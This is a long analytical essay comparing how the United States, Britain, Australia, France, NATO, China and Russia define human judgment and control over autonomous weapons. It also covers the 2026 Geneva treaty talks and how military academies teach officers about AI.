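The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost its communications link. The 2023 text lacks that rule. The practical effect is probably small, because a drone intended to choose its own targets after losing the link would be an autonomous weapon and would need the senior review. But engineers now have to work this out from the definitions.

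The standard for testing also became more modest in 2023. The measures on testing, training and doctrine, which in 2012 were to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, are now to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Human Rights Watch counts six uses of "sufficient confidence" in the new text and none in the old, and regards the change as a weakening. The new wording is also more realistic, since no test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave everywhere it is used in a war. Other requirements became stricter. A weapon must now keep to an intended area as well as an intended time, and a substantial change to its algorithms or its targets requires a new senior review.

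Human Rights Watch also objects to a new definition of "unintended engagement". The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. A strike that hits its intended target, a launcher, but also wrecks a clinic's power supply might no longer count as an unintended engagement. An official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the term. The wording partly supports this account, because the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow.

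### Judgment or control

The drafters also deleted several uses of the word "control". For example, the 2012 version referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 version refers to interference. An official told Human Rights Watch that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that dropping it was "cleaner". The word remains in the definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which requires the operator to keep control over the choice of targets.

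This tidying up fits the American position at the UN weapons talks in Geneva, where US diplomats have repeatedly objected to the word "control". They first distinguish the decision to use force from the handling of the weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment, under the policy, means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require anyone to operate it manually. For example, a pilot who fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft has made all those decisions but doesn't steer the missile afterwards.

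In a paper for the August 2018 talks, the United States called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and denied that there is a "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. In another paper that year, the United States argued that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If so, requiring more manual control could sometimes lead to deaths that a better machine would have prevented.

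Human Rights Watch replies that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The difference matters after launch. A commander might send a drone to strike a launcher on an empty road, with good information and every reason to think the strike lawful. If a school bus stops beside the launcher ten minutes later, the commander's sound judgment won't protect the children unless someone can call the drone off.

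The directive only partly answers this objection. It requires procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and the AI principles require the Pentagon to be able to switch off systems that show "unintended behavior". But that second requirement doesn't cover a drone that attacks the launcher it was sent to attack, because the drone is behaving as intended. Only operator-supervised weapons must let an operator step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Roff, who helped to develop the theory of meaningful human control, now thinks the phrase means much the same as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two are nearly the same when the user can recall the weapon, but otherwise the user's judgment ends at launch, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough.

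Human Rights Watch also points out that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. Horowitz answered in an interview with NOTUS that the drafters wrote the current version to be adaptable to new technologies. He has a point about variety, because a rule strict enough for a drone over a village would cripple a ship's missile defences.

But a standard can vary across weapons and still be definite for each one. The Pentagon could, for example, require anyone approving a launcher strike near houses to have live video and a second sensor, and it could publish that requirement. It may have made many such decisions in its internal reviews and procedures. Outsiders can't tell whether it has deliberately chosen what "appropriate" means for each weapon or left each unit to decide.

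### The order to rewrite it

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". The Pentagon moved to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company.

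Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the episode as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since a government can refuse to let a supplier set its rules and still keep strict rules of its own. But the dispute made the content of those rules more important, because "any lawful use" leaves the law and Pentagon policy as the only limits.

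President Trump then ordered a revision of the policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI carefully and that the systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

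The memorandum refers to authority, accountability and controllability, but does not use the words "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The term is related to "control", a word the Pentagon's drafters had removed in 2023. A program could operate within the chain of command in this sense by staying within limits that a general had approved, even if nobody examined the individual target.

 

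The short deadline worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also warned that an enemy might trigger such accidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste. He had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him later that month.

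No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a version that it hasn't released. By law it must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does. Until a new text appears, the public can't know whether the Pentagon has kept the sentence on human judgment.

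### Congress and the new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put the phrase into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association. This is a stronger duty than the one in the directive's central sentence, which requires designers to make such judgment possible, not the Pentagon to ensure that people use it.

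The draft bill would also require ways for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, along with records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Its operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check that weapons work in realistic conditions. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

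NOTUS points out that the text doesn't describe what human judgment would look like. An officer with four seconds to decide could have a stop button, a manual override and full monitoring data but no time to use them.

In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited it by its bill number, S. 4784, which suggests it had not become law.

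A new headquarters may bring a bigger change for officers. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military*). It will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and Hegseth also announced new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. A memorandum of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, though the memorandum's signatories think Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

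Under the directive, the services train and certify operators. If the new command takes over some of that work, officers whose careers depend on autonomous weapons will help decide how much human judgment the use of those weapons requires. They should understand the technology better than most of their colleagues, and they will also have more reason to want it used. The command plans to have troops and engineers adapt equipment together in quick cycles, which will make it harder to fulfill the duty to retest software after each change.

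### Reviews that outsiders can't see

The directive's strongest safeguard, the senior review, is also the hardest to check. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. In 2023 an official declined to tell Human Rights Watch whether that was still true. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports a similar refusal. Perhaps no American weapon has needed the review, or perhaps several have and the approvals are secret. Congress now receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, required until the end of 2029.

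Written policy is good evidence of what the Pentagon permits and expects of its officers, and it gives investigators a standard for judging a bad strike. But two units can both comply with the same directive even if one studies each truck for ten minutes and the other for ten seconds. The target records in the Senate bill would do more to reveal such differences, although they would mostly document the software's part in the decision and leave out what the officer was thinking.

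## Other doctrines compared: Britain, Australia, France, NATO, China and Russia

American officers have one public directive to debate. Other governments and NATO have set out their positions in very different kinds of documents. Britain has a binding instruction for people in defence who build, buy or use AI. Australia has a diplomatic paper from 2019 and a short AI policy from 2026. The fullest French statement comes from a committee that advises the defence minister, and NATO has six brief principles. China and Russia have mostly stated their positions in papers for diplomats in Geneva, which are of little use to a Chinese or Russian lieutenant deciding whether to attack a target.

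The table gives each actor's public answers to the same four questions. An answer with little detail means only that little is public, since officers may well have secret rules.

| | Main phrase | When a human must act | Who that human is | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Varies; the design must allow for judgment | Commanders and operators; senior officials approve some weapons | Each service certifies its operators; no common syllabus |
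| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Across the system's life; in use, by live supervision or by limits set beforehand | Depends on the system; each main defence organisation names an officer responsible for AI | People must be competent for their role with AI |
| Australia | "System of control" | At successive stages, from design to review after a strike | Many people; the commander answers for the strike | Training and certification form one stage; no published standard for AI-derived targets |
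| France | No "fully autonomous" lethal weapons; "partially autonomous" ones allowed | Before the mission, when command sets its limits, and then through supervision | The military command, under political authority | Competence is a condition of use |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | During development and use | Unspecified, but human responsibility must be clear | Left mainly to members |
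| China | "Human control"; "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems | At any time, by suspending the system | Unspecified in the Geneva papers | Little public detail |
| Russia | "Human control", in forms each state chooses | Unspecified | Unspecified, though officials remain responsible | Little public detail |

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how governments define autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone searches a wood for missile launchers, within a fixed boundary and for no more than two hours. The Pentagon would call it an autonomous weapon, but several of the other governments would not. They can therefore buy the drone while condemning autonomous weapons in strong terms.

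### Control across a system's life

The British phrase comes from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy. Under that policy, human involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A lieutenant who watches the drone's video, ready to press the abort key, therefore meets the standard. In the right context, a staff that draws the boundary, sets the two-hour limit and then turns to other work might also meet it.

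British diplomats had set out the reasoning in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on "human machine touchpoints". The paper argued that people shape what a weapon does when they write policy, design the system, test it, train its crew and plan the mission, so the final approval is only part of human control. Ekelhof reached much the same view from watching NATO targeting staffs. This view usefully includes the engineer who chose a drone's training images, who may have had more influence than anyone at headquarters over whether it mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher.

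In November 2024 the ministry turned the idea into an internal instruction, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, or JSP 936. It is wider than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons. A program that ranks launchers on a staff officer's screen probably falls under JSP 936 but not under the American directive. The main defence organisations must also each appoint a "Responsible AI Senior Officer", whom an investigator can question.

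The instruction is less helpful to the officer with ninety seconds. The Cove gives its wording as "appropriate human oversight", while the 2022 policy uses "involvement". Oversight suggests that somebody is watching, whereas involvement could end before launch. The officer could reasonably be unsure which applies to the drone over the wood.

Britain also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. That promise is hard to check without a definition. In 2017, British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, a standard almost no system would have met at the time. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

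Australia's "system of control" resembles the British approach. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australian diplomats described layers of control that start with the law and run through design, testing, training and rules of engagement to the review after a strike. They argued for judging the layers together, since a gap in one may not matter if another covers it. For example, if testers find that a drone confuses launchers with tankers, the rules of engagement could forbid its use near a fuel depot.

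Every layer can also have the same gap. The officer in The Cove's 0247 case has a lawful weapon, a trained staff and a legal adviser, and still doesn't know what standard to apply. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to ethical principles and "proportionate controls", but neither it nor published Australian targeting doctrine turns these requirements into a procedure. The Cove article argues that, in practice, Australian commanders in a coalition work to whatever standard the partner has built into the software.

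If that is right, the design of American products in effect sets part of Australia's doctrine on human control. A commander can obey Australian law and still use a system in which Americans decided what the screen shows, or how confident the program must be before it recommends a target.

The writer's main remedy is a matrix that would cross five phases of targeting with three speeds of operation and three roles for AI (supporting a decision, recommending a target, or recommending one and carrying out the strike). Each of the 45 cells would hold a line of doctrine. The article doesn't fill in any of them, which is understandable but shows how much the term "context-appropriate" leaves undecided.

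It is more concrete about what a unit could try in the meantime:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander repeats each before authorising a strike.
- Staff flag a recommendation if its data came from a partner or have no known origin, or if engineers have recently updated the model. The flag doesn't stop the strike, but it changes the paperwork and the later review.
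- A second officer must agree when the likely harm to civilians passes a threshold, or when the recommendation comes from an ally.
- The lawyer runs through five questions, one of which is whether the staff could identify the target as lawful without the AI.
- After a strike, the unit records the model, its confidence and the checks that people made.

The lawyer's question is probably the best of these, because answering it requires evidence that doesn't depend on the program. Reading out a confidence score of 0.94 is less useful, because the score will be wrong if the program is overconfident about trucks in woodland. This kind of ritual could even make a weak recommendation seem well tested.

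The article also recommends that lawyers review decision-support software again whenever its underlying model changes. It cites the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026, when a supplier's place in the system became uncertain within weeks. It also describes a more modest Australian idea from 2018, "minimally-just autonomy", under which engineers would design weapons to recognise protected objects and signs of surrender and hold fire. This would build a limited restraint into the weapon itself, which might protect a clinic with a red cross on its roof but would not protect a clinic without one.

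Experts outside government have also taken up the life-cycle approach. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collects proposals from surveys and interviews for a project with 47 participants, including serving and former military personnel, lawyers and engineers. They wanted users to train continuously and to report problems to developers after a system enters service. They also warned against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval", which can happen at the end of a long chain of controls when everybody trusts the earlier links. The organisers chose participants for their expertise, so the paper is a good list of what specialists recommend, but it can't show what military units do.

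### France and the chain of command

France starts from the command relationship. In an April 2021 opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from partially autonomous ones and rejected the fully autonomous ones. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own operating rules, go beyond the framework that people had set for it, and engage targets without any assessment by the military command.

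The committee objected partly on constitutional grounds. In France, the elected authorities direct the armed forces, and soldiers act on their orders. A machine that rewrites its own rules breaks this chain of command, because nobody in the chain has decided what it is now doing. The committee also thought such a machine incompatible with the law of war and with military ethics.

The French committee treats partially autonomous weapons differently. Command may assign them tasks that include identifying, classifying and engaging targets, as long as it has assessed the situation and set limits of time, space and purpose. The drone over the wood fits this description well. The committee would use "partially autonomous" for weapons that the Pentagon calls autonomous. It could accept the drone under conditions that it sums up as five Cs: command, control of risk, compliance, competence and confidence.

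This makes the French refusal narrower than it sounds. Florence Parly, then defence minister, had promised in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine. Under the committee's categories, a drone could still pick one truck out of several and destroy it if an officer had sent it to look for launchers there. Whether a machine has then taken the decision depends on whether "the decision" means the officer's order or the drone's choice of truck.

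The French line rules out a drone that learns during its mission that launchers often park beside barns and then starts to hunt barns. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open whether such a drone is allowed. Engineers can build a weapon to follow the French rule and testers can check that it does, but it is much harder to test whether an officer assessed the situation properly before launch.

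France and Germany later proposed a similar division in the Geneva talks. Their proposal would outlaw autonomous weapons that operate wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest.

### What NATO leaves to its members

NATO adopted its principles of responsible use in October 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles cover lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias. Under the responsibility principle, AI should be used with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. This wording is close to that of the Pentagon's AI principles from 2020. The governability principle is that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

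These principles contain very little about targeting because NATO mostly commands forces that belong to its members, who bring their own laws and restrictions. Turkey, Britain and France must all be able to agree to the same wording. A NATO commander can ask a national contingent to strike the launcher, but its own rules may forbid it.

NATO has been more definite about equipment. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters. French, British and American officers there may use three different phrases for human control, but they can now look at the same map and suggested targets. The system's settings probably affect their decisions more than the wording of the principles does.

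### China's two categories

China has told the Geneva talks since 2018 that it takes the danger of autonomous weapons seriously. Its position paper of that year listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
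5. They learn from their surroundings and develop in ways that exceed human expectations.

A 2022 paper kept much the same list and called such systems "unacceptable". It called other systems "acceptable" even if they are highly autonomous, as long as they stay under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and can comply with the law of war.

A weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, because its owner could not stop it and it might kill the owner's troops. The drone over the wood has a time limit and an abort key that works while the radio does, so China could call it acceptable. If jamming cuts the radio, nobody can suspend the drone, and it then fails a condition for acceptable weapons without meeting all the conditions for unacceptable ones. Many of the weapons that armed forces are now building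 fall between the two categories.

*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2023) compared what China, Russia and the United States say in Geneva with the weapons they pursue. It found that their positions differed enough to make agreement by consensus very difficult, while all three countries kept developing autonomous functions.

The texts that Chinese officers and military academics write for one another are more revealing than the diplomatic ones. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early study of this literature, found Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human thought. Some of them foresaw people moving from direct control to supervision, or out of the loop. Others describe humans planning and commanding while machines carry out the details. This resembles mission command with software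 as the subordinate, although the Chinese army has a different idea of command.

In the Chinese military, the Communist Party controls officers as well as weapons. A commander normally shares authority with a political commissar, and Party committees make important decisions collectively. The "human" in human control may therefore be a committee. In a planned campaign, this could mean that more people examine a decision. But a committee can't meet in ninety seconds, and a duty officer who expects to answer to a committee afterward may prefer an approved system's recommendation to a personal hunch.

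The Chinese Communist Party's control of the military could make China more or less willing to automate. Software that follows fixed limits doesn't defect and may look more obedient than an officer who acts on his own judgment. But a Party that worries about loyalty has reason to distrust a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Foreign analysts have argued both positions, and public evidence doesn't settle the question.

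Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables": commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has collected many such complaints. An army with this opinion of its officers has a reason to buy software that helps them decide. But the officers who most need that help would also be the least able to tell when the software is wrong, because they can't judge the situation themselves.

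Chinese authors also have doubts about military AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found repeated worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not rely on. These worries are evidence against the view that the Chinese military is eager to let machines decide when to fire.

All of this writing should be read with caution, because self-criticism is an established habit in Party institutions and complaints about incompetence can be used to argue for more training or a bigger budget. Articles in military journals are officers' opinions, and the operational doctrine that would show what a brigade must do is not public.

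### Russia accepts control and rejects a standard

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called human control important for complying with the law of war. But he said that "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states". He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

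Russian diplomats have said similar things for years. In earlier papers, they accepted that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or switch it off, but denied that direct control by a person is the only acceptable form of control. They objected to "meaningful human control" as a legal standard, arguing that the phrase has no basis in existing law and only politicises the talks.

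Some Western military lawyers and US diplomats have made similar objections. But the United States has published rules by which outsiders can judge it, even if their central word is vague. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022, which Russia presented in Geneva, but the public texts give little detail on which officer must approve a strike, or what information and training that officer needs. If each state chooses its own form of control and keeps the choice secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise.

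### Where the phrases meet

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and finished its text that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, including Britain, Australia and France, but not China or Russia. It isn't binding, and it uses the terms care, oversight and judgment where campaigners would use control. As Bode notes, it calls for senior officials to "effectively and appropriately oversee" military AI.

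Its clause on training is more specific. People who use military AI, or approve its use, should understand what it can and can't do well enough to make judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Covering commanders as well as operators is sensible, because the commander may know less about how the program fails.

The broader negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group worked on a text there from 2024 to 2026. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "context-appropriate" from Britain, "judgement" from the United States and "control" from the campaigners. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegates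 at an earlier session disagreed about what it meant.

The draft at least listed measures, saying that states should limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks. They should also ensure that a person assesses the legal obligations, that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. For the drone over the wood, this would mean a map boundary, a time limit, a short list of targets and a way to call it off. Most professional staffs would want these anyway. The restriction on the weapon changing its own mission resembles the French committee's position.

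The draft also named automation bias, which states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible". It listed this separately from training, whereas the Political Declaration treats automation bias as a problem for training to address. The difference could matter because, if operators approve whatever appears in a red box, an army can either train them to be more careful or redesign the display. The draft's wording allows both. Neither text mentions algorithm aversion.

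ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a later draft but pointed to two serious gaps. The draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A missile launcher is a military object wherever it is, but a civilian bus is a target only while it carries soldiers. A weapon with the bus on its target list may not detect that the soldiers have got off.

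### The text that survived in September

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate told the United Nations meeting the following week that the result was "quite below our expectations", after a few delegations had demanded late changes and important paragraphs had disappeared. He also warned of "a myriad of national approaches".

By then the central phrase had changed, and the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it as a requirement of control and human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked delegates to put "human" before both nouns. Without that adjective, "control" could include control by another machine, such as a program that keeps the drone inside its boundary after the officer's judgment ends at launch.

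On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate also said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey could join the consensus on that understanding, while Austria joined it in the hope of a treaty. An officer can learn little from the consensus when the states that joined it disagree this much about the phrase's effect.

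The report's definition of an autonomous weapon is more useful. Paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life without an operator's intervention. In den Bosch stressed that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Pentagon also considers how it intends to use a weapon, so Anduril's Altius drones might count as autonomous under the report's definition but semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's.

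The chair also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase close to the wording of the American directive, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system chooses among its members, the system still counts as autonomous. A drone that a crew sends after "any launcher in this wood" is therefore autonomous, while one sent against a single tank formation selected by a brigade is not. Neither the Geneva discussions nor the directive makes clear how this applies if the formation scatters.

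EJIL: Talk! raises a further problem with the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be functionally integrated, as a missile and its launcher are. The new wording could also cover a loose network in which one sensor finds the truck, a separate program identifies it and a weapon somewhere else strikes it. Some decision-support software might then count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. The chair thought the new words meant the same as the old ones. If he is wrong, the Geneva text, perhaps unintentionally, comes closer than Directive 3000.09 to covering the software that selects what a commander sees.

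### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The treaty's parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law is enough.

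Løvold (2026), a frustrated critic, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a text under which states would "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. The text already left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

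The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group has an agreed text to build on but any state can still stop it from becoming law.

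For now, officers will therefore continue to follow national doctrine. No new treaty under this convention is likely to govern how British or Chinese commanders approve strikes until at least 2028. States could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and Løvold thinks those that want rules will now have to do so. But the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out of such a treaty.

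### Different words, similar weapons

The equipment gives little sign that armed forces with different doctrines handle the same target differently. Many navies rely on guns and missiles that defend a ship at very short range, and Bode found fully automatic tracking and targeting in the Russian AK-630M, the French Crotale and the American Phalanx. In each case the crew has a few seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and that limit seems to have shaped the human role far more than the wording of any country's doctrine did.

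This comparison has two weaknesses. Engineers designed such weapons decades before governments wrote their present policies; the Phalanx, for example, entered service in the late 1970s. Nearly everyone also accepts a small human role in ship defence. A fairer test would compare weapons designed after the policies, for attacks that leave operators time to think.

A manufacturer can also change its description of a weapon without outsiders knowing whether the weapon itself has changed. The Turkish company STM once advertised its Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack without human supervision. STM then replied that the weapon's missions are "fully performed by the operator". Bode uses this case to show how uncertain outsiders are about what such weapons do. STM may have changed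 the software as well as the description, or it may have exaggerated in the earlier advertisement. A doctrine that relies on the manufacturer's description is subject to the same uncertainty.

Doctrine probably influences procurement and paperwork more than it influences the last ninety seconds before a strike. Britain's JSP 936 gives investigators a named officer to question, and French policy would stop an engineer from shipping a drone that changes its own mission. The American senior review might delay or end a project. None of these determines how long a tired captain looks at a truck before approving a strike, and coalition software may lead captains from several countries to assess it in much the same way.

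For better evidence, researchers would need to see each military's rules of engagement, its software's default settings, how long staff spent on each target and which recommendations they rejected. Governments, including democratic ones, keep nearly all of this secret. For China and Russia, even the basic training requirements are hard to find.

A multinational headquarters would be a good place to test whether doctrine affects officers' decisions, because officers from several countries see the same recommendation there under different national rules. An exercise director could place a tanker among the launchers and give every officer the same video and two minutes to respond. If British officers asked for a second sensor much more often than American officers of similar rank and experience, doctrine might be part of the reason. If the two groups behaved alike, the long argument over "judgment",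 "involvement" and "control" would seem less important to how officers decide in practice. No such comparison appears to be public.

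## What officers are taught and what they write

Armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret, but they publish course descriptions, and officers publish many articles. Both are good evidence of the professional norms officers are supposed to hold, such as when to question a machine and who answers for the result, but weaker evidence of what officers do when they have little time to decide.

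### Teaching cadets

West Point, the US Army's officer academy, now teaches AI to every cadet, according to its *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Starting with the Class of 2029, first-year cadets must take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. In CY305, another core course, cadets use generative AI in projects on emerging warfare. Those who aren't majoring in engineering can add three courses in programming, data engineering and building AI models, and West Point also offers an AI minor.

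The academy wants its cadets to reach "justified confidence", according to a passage from Kahn and colleagues in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The term means much the same as calibrated trust. The course descriptions emphasise the confidence more than the justification. In CY305, for example, cadets see how AI speeds up work and lets people with little training use computing tools. To justify their confidence, they would also need projects in which the software looks right but is wrong. Instructors may well set such projects, though the published outline doesn't mention any.

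West Point also chooses an intellectual theme each year. The theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield", which Kahn and colleagues describe as exploring human agency and new technology in war. The theme for 2025–26 was "Projecting Lethality". The second theme gives an instructor less reason to spend an hour on when to distrust a targeting program, though a slogan is weak evidence of what is taught. A task force has coordinated the academy's AI work for two years, and its priorities still include defining the knowledge, skills and attitudes cadets should have at graduation.

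Australia has put more of its effort into ethics. The Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra, which educates trainee officers from all three services, has had a military ethics programme since at least 2009 (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 2026). The subject became urgent in 2020, when an official inquiry found credible evidence that 25 Australian personnel had been involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. The armed forces then introduced a standard ethics package for all their members and published a doctrine on military ethics in 2021.

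Cadets also learn the Red Card, a pocket card on when they may open fire. In a simulated shooting exercise in 2024, the researchers showed cadets the card and told them to fire only after "a positive identification of hostile intent". They also warned that civilians in the area carried weapons and that carrying one did not by itself make someone an enemy. Someone looking through a gunsight can apply this rule, but Australia has published nothing as simple for the staff officer who has to decide whether to believe a label on a truck.

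The researchers asked the 81 cadets who volunteered about their training. Sixty-seven were in their third year. Fifty-eight knew the Red Card and another 20 knew it somewhat, but only 40 had completed the introductory course in military ethics. Thirty thought they would benefit from learning more about the law and ethics of war, and 37 "somewhat" agreed. The researchers recommend adding scenarios with AI-assisted decisions to military training, which suggests that such scenarios weren't yet a standard part of it.

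### Teaching majors and colonels

Officers attend a staff college in mid-career, and some later attend a war college. In an elective at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, the first class opens with the question of how many students know how their rifle works. "AI is just another weapon system," the instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Williams, says in the Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*.

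Comparing AI to a rifle is a good way to persuade soldiers that they need to understand a tool and how it malfunctions. But a soldier notices when a rifle jams because it stops firing. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors often look plausible, so students also need to learn to suspect a system that appears to be working.

The college is also bringing Palantir's Maven into its teaching, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Majors will be able to practise with the software before they depend on it in a headquarters. In *Designing AI Integration*, Noll and McConnell, two members of the college community, tell colleagues to concentrate on the process around the tool. They quote the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine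 and a worse process. The best chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, so the example is no longer encouraging. But the advice is still sound for targeting, where a staff can decide who checks a recommendation and against what evidence.

Other American colleges teach AI in shorter formats. *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (2025) describes the Marine Corps War College's pilot programmes in planning and wargaming, which follow the principle that AI supports leadership and doesn't replace it. The U.S. Naval War College (2026) held student sessions in July with speakers who included military lawyers. Army War College faculty taught Pennsylvania National Guard members a two-day course that covered where AI can responsibly help with planning and staff work (Smith, 2026, *AI education enhances workforce productivity*).

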